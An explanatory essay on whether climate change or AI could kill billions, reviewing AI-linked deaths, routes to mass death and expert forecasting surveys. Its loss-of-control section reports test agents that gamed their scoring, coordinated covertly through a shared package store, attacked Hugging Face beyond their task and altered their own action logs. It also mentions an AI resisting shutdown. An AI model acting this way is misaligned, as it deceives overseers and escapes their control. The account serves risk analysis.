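How much would have to go wrong differs enormously between warming killing billions, ending civilisation and ending the human species, though people often treat these as the same claim.

The death of two billion people would be the worst disaster in history, but it would leave about six billion alive, as many as in 1999. Civilisation might well survive. The Black Death killed at least a third of Europe's people in the 14th century, but the continent's towns, churches and kingdoms outlasted it. Famine spread over decades could kill very many people in poor countries while rich countries carried on much as before.

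The end of civilisation means that states, trade and technical knowledge break down across the world and stay broken for a long time. This would almost certainly kill billions, because most people depend on food that others grow, transport and sell. The collapse could begin with fewer deaths, for example if a food crisis led to a war between nuclear powers. The case for concern is strongest here, because neither climate models nor mortality studies can rule out such a chain of events.

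Extinction is much harder to cause. If 99.9% of people died, 8 million would remain, far more than the forecasting tournament's extinction threshold of 5,000. Warming would have to make every region uninhabitable, including Patagonia, Siberia and the coast of Greenland, faster than small groups could adapt. Life was abundant in at least three periods of the distant past when the planet was more than 10°C hotter than in preindustrial times.

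Some writers think warming could cause human extinction. Mark Lynas, who criticised the claim of a billion deaths at 2°C, has written that 6°C "imperils even the survival of humans as a species", a line that Kemp and colleagues quote. But neither he nor Kemp's team identifies a way for heat alone to kill the last few thousand people. A runaway greenhouse effect like the one on Venus would kill everyone, but calculations suggest that burning all the world's fossil fuels would not start one.

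Even if people survived a collapse, they might never rebuild, which would also be an existential catastrophe. Kemp and colleagues worry that a hotter and less stable climate could make recovery harder after a nuclear war or another disaster. Survivors would have to farm in conditions that no previous civilisation had faced, though they would have seeds, tools and books that the first farmers lacked.

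## How could AI cause deaths on that scale?

AI could cause mass death mainly by worsening older dangers such as disease, war or the failure of food and water supplies. Every proposed route includes at least one step that nobody has seen happen. Engineered disease and nuclear war are the most worrying, because either could kill hundreds of millions of people even if no AI system surpasses humans in general ability. The deaths linked to AI so far come from car crashes, suicides and air strikes, and they are weak evidence about whether AI will cause far more.

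### Deaths linked to AI so far

Nobody keeps a reliable count of deaths caused by AI. For *Death by AI*, Lauri Tuovinen searched three public databases for incidents in which AI had killed someone or nearly had. More than 50 of the incidents involved robots, including well over 30 fatal crashes of self-driving or partly self-driving cars. Many of the other robots had no AI, and in many of the crashes it was unclear whether the driving software was on.

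| Type | Reported deaths | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla's Autopilot | 17 in the US, 2019–2023 | Whether the software was on, or at fault |
| Chatbots | 7 suicides in lawsuits filed by the end of 2025 | Whether the person would have died anyway |
| Military targeting | More than 150 in one strike in 2026 | Whether AI contributed to the mistake |
| Policing, welfare and health software | No total | Whether AI played any part |

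OECD's *Tesla Autopilot Linked to Hundreds of Crashes and 17 Deaths* (2023) links Autopilot to 17 deaths and 736 crashes. Investigators are still examining two fatal crashes in Texas and California, according to OECD's *Tesla AI-Driven Vehicle Crashes Spark Safety Concerns in the US* (2026).

The psychiatrist Joe Pierre counted at least 10 lawsuits over chatbots in an interview with Allen Frances, *The Psychiatrist’s Preview of Legal Cases Against Big AI* (2026). In *ChatGPT Now Linked to Way More Deaths Than the Caffeinated Lemonade*, Maggie Harrison Dupré counted nine publicly reported deaths tied to ChatGPT as of late 2025, including that of a man who killed his mother and then himself. Families have since sued over other deaths, including one in a mass shooting at Florida State University, according to the Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*. OpenAI denies responsibility for the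 death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself, and blames his misuse of the product.

These counts could be far too low or too high. About 700,000 people die by suicide each year, and ChatGPT had around 800 million weekly users in late 2025, roughly a tenth of humanity. Tens of thousands of its users would die by suicide each year even if it had no effect. Lawsuits cannot show how many of them the chatbot harmed, or how many other people it talked out of suicide. To estimate that, researchers would need to compare suicide rates among similar people who did and did not use it, much as they compare death rates on hot and mild days to estimate deaths from heat.

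### Routes as chains of steps

A route to mass death works only if every step in it happens. Its probability is:

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Each p is the chance of one step, given that the earlier steps have happened. Six steps with a 50% chance each give a combined chance of about 1.6%, while six steps with a 10% chance each give one in a million. Long chains therefore tend to be unlikely, and a single very hard step can protect people even if all the others are easy.

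The same arithmetic can also make the risk look too low. A capability that helps with one step often helps with the next, so later steps may be more likely to succeed than they appear. There may also be a way around a difficult step. And if 100 groups each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of completing every step, the chance that at least one of them succeeds is about 10%.

### Help with biological weapons

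For an AI-assisted pandemic to kill on that scale, someone must want to start one, get useful help from an AI system despite its makers' safeguards, produce a dangerous pathogen and release it. The disease must then spread faster than governments can respond and kill a large share of the people it infects.

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with money and trained scientists, attempted several biological attacks in the early 1990s. The attacks killed nobody, largely because the cult failed to produce an effective weapon. Many people worry that AI could give a similar group the skill that Aum Shinrikyo lacked.

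AI helps beginners answer questions about biology. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices worked on computer-based problems with or without large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. The models raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, or about three and a half times as high. The study calls this 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is a ratio of odds.

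*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helps novices with laboratory work. Over eight weeks, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked through tasks that model the production of a virus. They were randomly assigned to two groups: 77 could use the internet and leading AI models with their safety classifiers turned off, and 76 could use the internet without AI. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

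The AI group did get further at 21 of the 22 stages that the researchers tracked, and 69% of them grew cells successfully, compared with 55% of the internet group. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. The models often gave wrong answers about which genetic material to order, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

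Nine people in all completed the core tasks, too few to rule out that AI more than doubles the chance of success. The trial also used models from mid-2025, and later ones are much more capable. In June 2026, Anthropic stated in its system card for Claude Mythos 5 that the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards, but judged that it had not crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. This is consistent with the trial, because a well-funded team of biologists has much less trouble with laboratory work than a student does. But Anthropic was judging its own product, and no published trial has tested newer models in a laboratory in the same way.

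AI could increase both the number of attempts to start a pandemic and each attempt's chance of success. Suppose five groups tried each year, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of succeeding. The overall risk would be about 1 in 2,000 a year. If AI doubled each group's chance and enabled ten times as many groups to try, the risk would rise to about 1 in 100 a year. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why AI could matter even if it helped each user only modestly.

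Nobody has shown that AI could help create a pathogen that kills hundreds of millions of people before vaccines, isolation and changes in behaviour slow it down. Even the 1918 influenza killed less than 10% of the world's population, the forecasting tournament's threshold for a catastrophe, though a designed disease might be worse.

### Attacks on power, water and hospitals

An attacker would have to break into the computers that run vital services and cause damage that engineers could not quickly repair. To kill on the largest scale, the attacker would have to do this in many countries at once and keep services down long enough for people to run out of food and clean water.

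AI has made it easier to break into computer systems. In July 2026, AI agents hacked Hugging Face over several days without a person directing them. But breaking into a company's servers is different from keeping a city without water. When hackers cut off power to about 230,000 customers in Ukraine in December 2015, engineers restored it within hours by operating switches by hand.

A short blackout would also kill too few people to reach the tournament's threshold. The blackout simulated for Phoenix killed close to 1% of the population. If a blackout that deadly hit everyone in the world, about 80 million people would die, a tenth of the threshold. Only a failure lasting weeks or months across much of the world could kill more, and no attack has come close to causing one. Attacks on hospitals and local grids could still kill thousands.

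### Military use and nuclear escalation

Armies already use AI to choose targets faster. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) describes the Maven Smart System, which combines satellite images, drone footage and other intelligence, then ranks targets and suggests weapons. The United States used it in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, when American forces hit more than 1,000 targets.

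One of those targets was an elementary school in Minab, where the strike killed more than 150 people, most of them children. People disagree about how much AI was to blame. The Los Angeles Times' *No, AI bots won’t extinguish humanity on their own* (2026) states that the military relied on AI to identify the school as a target. Reed Albergotti's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (2026) reports instead that human analysts had put the site on a target list and failed to notice that part of the compound had become a school. His sources think AI might have caught the mistake. An analyst had noticed changes at the site as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system not linked to the main targeting database, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*.

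Bloomberg's account of the unpublished Pentagon inquiry falls between these versions. Some staff relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag outdated intelligence, according to the Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. Palantir, which makes Maven, says that it isn't responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. If Bloomberg's account is right, AI contributed to the deaths even though it did not choose the school, because some staff checked less carefully when they thought the software was checking for them.

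The same misplaced trust would be far more dangerous in a nuclear crisis. For this to cause deaths on that scale, a warning system would have to falsely indicate an attack, or AI would have to speed up a conventional war until leaders felt they had no time to wait. Leaders would then have to launch nuclear weapons, and the other side would have to retaliate. In 1983, a Soviet satellite system mistook sunlight on clouds for American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm. An officer might not question a better system after seeing it be right a thousand times.

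Nuclear weapons, unlike a designed pathogen, already exist. In 2022, Lili Xia and colleagues estimated that a nuclear war between India and Pakistan could kill more than two billion people, and one between the United States and Russia more than five billion. Most would starve after soot blocked sunlight and ruined harvests. Critics doubt that so much soot would rise high enough to do this, but even a much smaller famine could exceed the tournament's threshold.

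There is no evidence that AI makes a nuclear launch more likely. In 2024, the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. AI could lower the risk by detecting false alarms.

Autonomous weapons could also kill without a nuclear war. Tuovinen mentions Kargu-2 drones in Libya, which may have been the first fully autonomous weapons to attack people. But each drone kills few people, so killing hundreds of millions this way would take an enormous arsenal that nobody managed to destroy during the war.

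### Loss of control over AI systems

Loss of control leads to mass death only if a system that pursues an unintended goal and escapes correction also gains the means to kill. The system does not have to hate anyone to do this. Business Today gives the example of a system that prevents people from shutting it down because a shutdown would stop it from finishing its task.

The best evidence for the early steps is the attack on Hugging Face. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, sent two staff and a colleague from Redwood Research into OpenAI for six days to study the attack. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports their findings. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on hacking exercises that required each agent to get a secret code from a piece of software. Some exercises were impossible because of mistakes in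 the test.

The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but some found that they could leave messages in a shared store of software packages. About 1,200 used it as a message board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files, mostly about how to cheat. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the secret codes, but they wrongly expected the scoring program to check how they had obtained them. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, seemingly to find out how the scoring worked. Agents noted in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned task and joined anyway.

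The agents also tried to alter the records of their own actions, which people rely on to notice when a system misbehaves. In about 7% of the transcripts METR examined, they succeeded in some places, on a small scale. The investigators caution that there was so much data that they had to analyse it with AI agents, which were often unreliable, and that the data left out some of the activity.

METR had already documented dozens of other such incidents across the major AI companies, according to The Decoder. Together they are good evidence that current systems sometimes exceed their instructions, work together to do so and hide it, but not that such systems kill. The agents were trying to get a passing score on a test, and hurting people would not have helped them do that.

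Michael Klare (2026) uses the incident in *How AI Could Kill Us All* to argue that a superintelligent AI would pursue its own interests with no loyalty to its creators. The evidence does not support so strong a claim. OpenAI had trained its models to persist, so their behaviour looks more like an extreme attempt to finish the assignment than a rejection of it.

The Los Angeles Times reports that the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, like Hattiangadi and colleagues, blames the people who ran the test. OpenAI had accidentally left a route to the internet open. Philip Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, adds that the operators could have switched the agents off at any time if they had been paying attention. But an off switch protects people only if somebody notices the danger in time.

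The largest gap is between an AI system cheating on a test and one gaining lasting power in the physical world. To kill many people, an AI system would still need a pathogen, a weapon or control of vital services, so it would face most of the obstacles that stop human attackers. It would also need people to run power stations and repair its computers. A far more capable system might overcome these obstacles, but no existing system has shown that it can.

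### Slow dependence on automated systems

The slow accident that Seth Baum described could happen without an attack or an AI acting against its instructions. People would have to hand over farms, ports, power grids and hospitals to AI, then lose the skills and equipment to run them by hand. A fault would have to stop many of these systems at once, and repairs would have to take so long that people died of hunger, thirst or untreated illness.

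The early steps are already visible on a small scale. Tuovinen lists deaths linked to software used to staff a care home and to rank patients for liver transplants, though AI's role in some of these cases is unclear. The staff who expected Maven to catch outdated intelligence had also come to depend on it for a check that people used to make.

One fault can stop many systems at once. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals around the world. The software was not an AI agent, but its failure was widespread because so many organisations used it. Most recovered within days because staff could restart the machines and work on paper in the meantime.

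Nobody has shown that people would give up such fallbacks everywhere, or that they would fail to rebuild them after smaller breakdowns. Companies and governments usually respond to a failure by adding a backup. The route becomes more plausible if the systems work almost perfectly for decades, because backups then look like a waste of money.

### The case that no realistic route exists

Many sceptics accept that AI can do harm but see no basis for concluding that it could kill everyone. Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, calls such forecasts "prophecies" because each relies on assumptions that nobody can test. He and his colleagues studied whether AI could cause human extinction through nuclear weapons, pathogens or deliberate changes to the climate. They couldn't rule it out, but found that any attempt would have to overcome major obstacles, according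 to the Los Angeles Times.

Sebastian Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, objects that the danger is never defined. He uses a standard formula from risk analysis:

R = H × E × V

Risk depends on the probability of a hazard, such as a flood, the value of what lies in its path, and how vulnerable those things are. People who warn about extinction from AI are clear about what lies in the path, which is every human life, but they often name the hazard only as "AI". Without a specific hazard, nobody can estimate its probability or how vulnerable people are to it.

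This objection is strong against vague warnings. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 with a warning that AI could kill everyone. When CNN asked him how this might happen, he pointed to the Hugging Face attack. Ball thinks the interviewer should have asked whether that was all he had. The objection is weaker against a specific hazard such as an engineered pandemic, whose steps researchers can study separately, as Hong and colleagues did. RAND's conclusion also concerns extinction, and a pathogen could kill 800 million people without reaching the remote communities that would have to die for humanity to end.

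Some people who fear AI think they should not have to describe in detail how it would kill people. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best known, has long argued that people facing a much smarter machine would be like a beginner playing chess against a grandmaster, who can be sure of losing without knowing which moves will beat them. The comparison assumes much of what is in dispute. A grandmaster wants to win and the rules make winning possible, but sceptics doubt both that an AI system would want to kill people and that intelligence alone would enable it to.

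According to Business Today, one contributor to *MIT Technology Review* argues that today's AI has no realistic way to cause deaths on that scale. Another replies that developments people once dismissed as speculation have become more plausible. Both can be right, because the first is describing present systems and the second is describing where the technology is heading.

### The argument about who sets the terms

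In his October 2026 essay *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Philip Ball thinks the real problem is how the debate is framed. In his view, the AI industry has taught the public to see its leaders as geniuses building something beyond ordinary understanding, and journalists then treat any employee's fears as expert knowledge. But building a language model does not make someone an expert on epidemics, power grids or war, and most of the steps above depend on those subjects.

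AI companies may also have a commercial motive for such warnings, which make their products sound powerful. The Los Angeles Times calls this "doom-bragging" and suggests it as one possible explanation for a reported warning of existential risk in Anthropic's draft prospectus for investors. Another is prudence, since it would look odd to leave out a risk that the company's chief executive has discussed in public.

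Doubtful motives are a reason to check a claim, but they don't make it false. Ball notes that the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the physicist Stephen Hawking gave similar warnings years ago, and neither was selling AI. Ball also accepted in his September article that Coxon was sincere. His argument is most convincing as advice to ask other experts, such as virologists and power engineers, who can judge many of the steps better than programmers can.

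### Whether intelligence is a single growing power

Steven Pinker, a psychologist at Harvard, argues that any intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others, and that it can learn about the world only by observing and experimenting. He rejects the idea that intelligence is a single scale of power rising from animals to people to an all-knowing machine. If he is right, better scores on mathematics or coding tests do not mean that AI is getting closer to being able to cause a pandemic.

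In an open letter replying to Pinker, the blogger Scott Alexander points out that each generation of OpenAI's GPT models has been better than the last at nearly everything, from translation to forecasting. He also cites research in which one general factor explained about 80% of the variation in AI models' test scores, much as a general factor links people's results on different mental tests. He expects progress to level off eventually, but sees no reason for that to happen just below human ability.

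Words such as "bigger" and "smarter" are vague in close cases but clear in extreme ones. Alexander illustrates this with a 2017 parody paper that "proves" machines can never be larger than people, since size has many dimensions and a snake is longer than a person but not taller. Yet a cruise ship is plainly bigger than a human.

This is a good answer to the claim that nobody can call one system more intelligent than another, but Pinker's point about experiments is harder to dismiss. Hong and colleagues note that leading models beat experts on written biology tests, but access to such models did not help novices complete the laboratory work. The trial measured people using AI rather than AI working alone, so it does not show a permanent limit. It does show that skill on a test can fail to carry over to the physical world, where most of the steps towards mass death would have to happen.

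### Why the lack of past disasters is weak evidence

ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and nearly four years later AI has not caused a catastrophe. How much this should reassure anyone depends on what they believed before:

odds after = odds before × P(no disaster | high risk) / P(no disaster | low risk)

Suppose someone thinks AI is equally likely to carry a 5% yearly risk of catastrophe or almost none. Four years without a catastrophe would have a probability of about 81% (0.95⁴) if the yearly risk were 5%, and would be nearly certain if there were almost no risk. After four such years, the person should therefore lower the probability of the 5% risk only slightly, from 50% to about 45%.

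Even that assumes the risk has been the same every year. Most people who fear AI expect the danger to come from future systems that are much more capable than those of the past four years. There would have been no disaster yet whether or not they are right, so the lack of one isn't evidence either way. With climate change, past deaths are a useful guide to future ones, because a 35°C day affects the human body much as it did in 1990.

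The record is still some evidence against the view that the systems of 2023 or 2024 were already likely to cause a catastrophe. It also suggests that AI has not made mass killing easy, because if it had, some of its hundreds of millions of users would probably have carried out smaller successful attacks with its help. The few known cases, such as the Florida State University shooting, involve ordinary weapons and a disputed contribution from a chatbot. A large accident might also follow a series of smaller ones, as often happens in industry, but a pandemic or a nuclear war could come with little such warning.

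In 1944, nuclear weapons had never killed anyone, but physicists had good reason to expect that they would, because they had split uranium atoms and run a controlled chain reaction in Chicago. People who expect mass death from AI have much less evidence: a laboratory trial with a weak result, computer-based tests with a stronger one, and a break-in that hurt nobody.

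## How likely do forecasters think it is that AI kills a large part of humanity?

In the largest forecasting tournament on the subject, the median AI expert gave a 12% chance that AI will cause a catastrophe by 2100, meaning the death of at least 10% of humanity within a five-year period. The median superforecaster gave about 2%. Both groups made these forecasts in 2022, before ChatGPT existed. Unless such a catastrophe happens, nobody can check the forecasts before 2100. Most later surveys have covered other outcomes, such as extinction, loss of power or financial damage, so their results can't simply replace the tournament's.

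### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Participants first made forecasts alone. Superforecasters and experts then discussed the questions in separate groups. Next, the organisers merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts, and the combined teams argued and forecast again (*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk*, 2023). In the last stage, each team read another team's summary of its arguments.

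The organisers could not reward forecasters in 2022 for being right about 2100, so for distant years they used reciprocal scoring, in which participants also predicted what the other superforecasters and experts would say, and the closest predictions scored highest. They also gave prizes for written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Reciprocal scoring encourages participants to take opposing views seriously, but it gives them little direct reason to get their own forecasts right, because their score depends on predicting other people's answers.

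Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the Forecasting Research Institute, gives these medians:

| Outcome caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

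Both groups thought most AI catastrophes would leave survivors. The experts put the chance of extinction at a quarter of the chance of catastrophe, and the superforecasters put it at less than a fifth. Many participants doubted that an AI system would make the effort to kill the millions of people who live in remote places.

The superforecasters gave nuclear war a 4% chance of causing a catastrophe, higher than AI's, but only a 0.074% chance of causing extinction, much lower than AI's. Their median estimate of the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 was 9%, compared with 20% for the experts, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. Hadshar's table has no row for climate change, so the tournament offers no climate forecast to compare with the one for AI.

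The discussion was meant to bring the groups together, but neither side moved the other much in four months, according to *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025). The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years, and they overestimated how worried other people were. The paper suggests that people look for evidence that confirms their views, and do so more freely when no result will soon prove them wrong. The same could be true of confident sceptics.

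The experts were also an unusual sample. Only about 30 answered the AI questions. About 42% of all the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where many people worry about AI, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. According to a reader's comment on the institute's announcement, about half the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. If the experts who were less worried about the end of the world were more likely to drop out, the final median would be too high.

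Some participants also doubted the forecasters' expertise. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who worried about AI more than most, did not notice anyone with substantial knowledge of machine learning among the people he dealt with. Scott Alexander quotes his account in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* (2023). McCluskey also thought that 59 questions were too many, because the teams never had time to examine the few they disagreed on.

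### How the forecasts have held up

The forecasters stopped updating on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The institute went back to a few of them in May 2023, after GPT-4 had come out, and they mostly kept their forecasts, according to Astral Codex Ten. Users of the forecasting site Metaculus, however, raised their estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe from 6% to 15% between the summers of 2022 and 2023.

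By September 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares them with the forecasts. AI had improved faster than either group expected, and the superforecasters were further off:

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
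|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts gave each of the four results between two and four times the probability that the superforecasters did. The results are closely related, because they all came from the same rapid improvement in language models, so together they should count as little more than one piece of evidence. That favours the experts' view of AI progress by perhaps 3 to 1. Multiplying the four ratios would give about 65 to 1, but only if the results were independent.

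Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both groups expected too much progress in climate technology, and the experts did worse there. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, while the median forecast was 0.32 million among superforecasters and 0.60 million among experts. Superforecasters tend to forecast against rapid change, which helped them more on carbon capture than on AI.

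The institute also found no meaningful link between participants' accuracy on these questions and their estimates of the long-term risks, so readers can't use the results so far to judge whose forecasts for 2100 to believe.

After the tournament, the institute asked participants how likely extinction by 2100 would be if AGI arrived by 2070. Among the superforecasters who answered, the median was 1%, up from 0.225% for extinction from AI in the tournament. Among the experts who answered, it rose from 2% to 6%. These answers suggest that if the superforecasters' main mistake was to expect AGI too late, correcting it would raise their estimate about fourfold, to a sixth of the experts'. Most of the disagreement is therefore about what happens once AGI exists. However, the survey did not ask about AGI arriving by 2030, which might have worried the superforecasters more because it would leave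 less time to prepare.

The institute's later forecasts of deaths involving AI are about a smaller disaster. In 2025, it published a study in which biology and biosecurity experts estimated the chance that people would deliberately or accidentally start an epidemic that kills more than 100,000. Their median estimate was 0.3% a year. It rose to 1.5% if AI could match a team of leading virologists at solving laboratory problems, and fell back to 0.4% if companies and governments also adopted strong safeguards. Most of the experts expected AI to reach that level after 2030, but in a test done for the study, an OpenAI model already had.

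At 1.5% a year, the chance of at least one such epidemic in ten years would be about 14%. The tournament's experts gave a similar probability, 12%, for a catastrophe, which requires at least 8,000 times as many deaths.

### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried experts

In April and May 2023, the institute tried again to find out why people disagree about AI risk. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, studied 11 people who thought the risk was tiny, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 experts who thought it was large. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31.

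The forecasters predicted whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, using a stricter definition than usual. To count, a catastrophe had to cause human extinction, or a collapse that kept the population below 1 million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. A lasting tyranny over a large population would not have counted.

The sceptics' median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried participants' median fell from 25% to 20%, though three of the six who lowered their forecasts attributed the change to the attention that politicians and the public had begun to give AI after GPT-4. By the end, each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was probably not the main reason they disagreed.

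Participants also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers by 2030 would change people's minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI systems could copy themselves and avoid being shut down. Even learning the answer would be expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair only from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points.

A good crux can have such a small expected effect because of a rule of probability. If U is the catastrophe and C is one answer to the question, then:

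P(U) = P(C) × P(U | C) + P(not C) × P(U | not C)

Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of someone who puts the risk at 25% and sees a 20% chance of a reassuring answer. That answer would lower their estimate to 6.2%; otherwise, it would rise to 29.7%. Weighted by their probabilities, the two estimates still average 25% (0.2 × 6.2 + 0.8 × 29.7 = 25). Each side already expects the answer that fits its view, so only an unexpected answer would change its estimate much.

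Much of the gap between the sceptics' and the worried group's forecasts for 2100 is a disagreement about timing. Both groups gave a chance of about 90% that AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically important mental work by 2100. But the worried group's median date for AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics gave a 30% chance of a very bad outcome from AI within the next thousand years, and the worried group gave 40%. Those outcomes included extinction, the loss of half the population and widespread misery.

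The rest of the disagreement comes from different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and distrusted arguments with many steps. The worried group started from the extinction of many large mammals after humans arrived on their continents. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary pointed out that anyone who predicts a break with history needs a long argument, while a sceptic can point to the record. Another replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, even if only one side needs to make them.

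The sceptics said real demonstrations of dangerous behaviour would persuade them more than theory. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is partly such a demonstration, because the agents broke out of their test and hid some of what they did. Nobody has published new forecasts from the same people, so it is unclear whether the attack changed their minds.

### Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, surveys people who have published at leading AI conferences and in leading journals. Its edition from autumn 2023, published as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), drew 2,778 responses. It put three versions of a question about extinction to different respondents. Each asked "What probability do you put on" one of these outcomes, and applied it to "the human species":

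| Outcome in the question | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same harm from "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | 10% | 19.4% |
| The first outcome "within the next 100 years" | 5% | 14.4% |

The second outcome is a special case of the first, because losing control of AI is only one way for AI to destroy or disempower humanity. It therefore can't be more likely than the first, yet its median estimate is twice as high. Mentioning loss of control probably raised the estimates by making a specific danger easier to imagine.

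Questions about timing produced an even larger gap. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047, but it didn't reach 50% for machines that could do every occupation better and more cheaply until 2116. Occupations are made up of tasks, so the two dates should be close together.

The extinction questions are also a poor guide to how many deaths respondents expect, because they include "disempowerment". That could mean that people live on under machines that make all the important decisions, and a respondent who answers 10% might think this outcome much more likely than extinction.

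Only about 15% of the researchers contacted took part. If 40% of those who answered put the risk at 10% or more, but only 10% of those who didn't answer would have, the share among all the researchers contacted would be 14.5%. There is no evidence that nonresponse bias is this large, but the response rate is low enough to make it possible.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found that those least familiar with AI safety were also the least concerned. Only 21% of them had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that gaining resources and avoiding being switched off would be useful to AI systems with very different goals. Learning the arguments may make people worry, but worried people also have more reason to read about AI safety, and the survey can't separate these explanations.

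### The 2026 Delphi study

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and then revise their answers. In three rounds in late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 kinds of AI risk over the next five years. They gave 18 of the 24 at least a 10% chance of a "catastrophic" outcome if organisations and governments carried on as usual. The highest estimate was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities such as designing weapons or deceiving people.

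The Delphi study defines a catastrophe differently from the tournament, so its much higher forecasts aren't directly comparable with the tournament's forecasts of at most a 0.35% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030. In the Delphi study, an outcome is catastrophic if it kills more than 1 million people, costs more than $100 billion, or does comparable damage to something intangible, such as democracy or privacy. A computer failure as costly as Hurricane Harvey, which did about $125 billion of damage in the United States in 2017 and killed around 100 people, would qualify even if nobody died.

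An expert who gives a risk a 20% chance of a catastrophic outcome could mean a 19% chance of a huge financial loss and a 1% chance of a million deaths, or the reverse. The published percentage would be the same. Even the threshold of a million deaths is far below the 800 million that the tournament required.

Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds for different harms may not be equivalent, that experts may have concentrated on whichever harm was easiest to quantify, and that the percentages describe beliefs rather than measured frequencies. The 24 percentages also can't be added together, because the categories overlap. For example, AI that helps someone build a biological weapon could belong under dangerous capabilities or under weapons and cyberattacks.

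The study is useful for its purpose, which was to compare AI risks with one another. But its introduction gives roughly 3% as the tournament forecasters' estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI, when that was the AI experts' median and the superforecasters' median was 0.38%.

### Personal estimates

Individuals' estimates are often higher than survey results. In 2026, Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the risk of disaster from AI at more than 10% within ten years. In *The Precipice*, Toby Ord estimated a 10% chance of existential catastrophe from AI by about 2120. Hadshar cites James Fodor's estimate of a 0.0005% chance of extinction from AI by the same date. Ord and Fodor were estimating different outcomes, but that can hardly explain why Ord's figure is 20,000 times higher.

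These estimates are beliefs, and even a careful person's number can rest largely on intuition. Scott Alexander put the chance of extinction from AI at 33% before he read the tournament's results, then lowered it to 20–25%, which he described as the lowest figure he could intuitively accept.

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith showed more of his working. In a report on AI that seeks power, he estimated six steps: that powerful planning systems become possible, that people have strong reasons to build them, that safe ones are harder to build than dangerous ones that look attractive, that some seek power and do great damage, that this leaves almost all of humanity permanently powerless, and that the result is an existential catastrophe. For 2070, he multiplied:

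0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 5%

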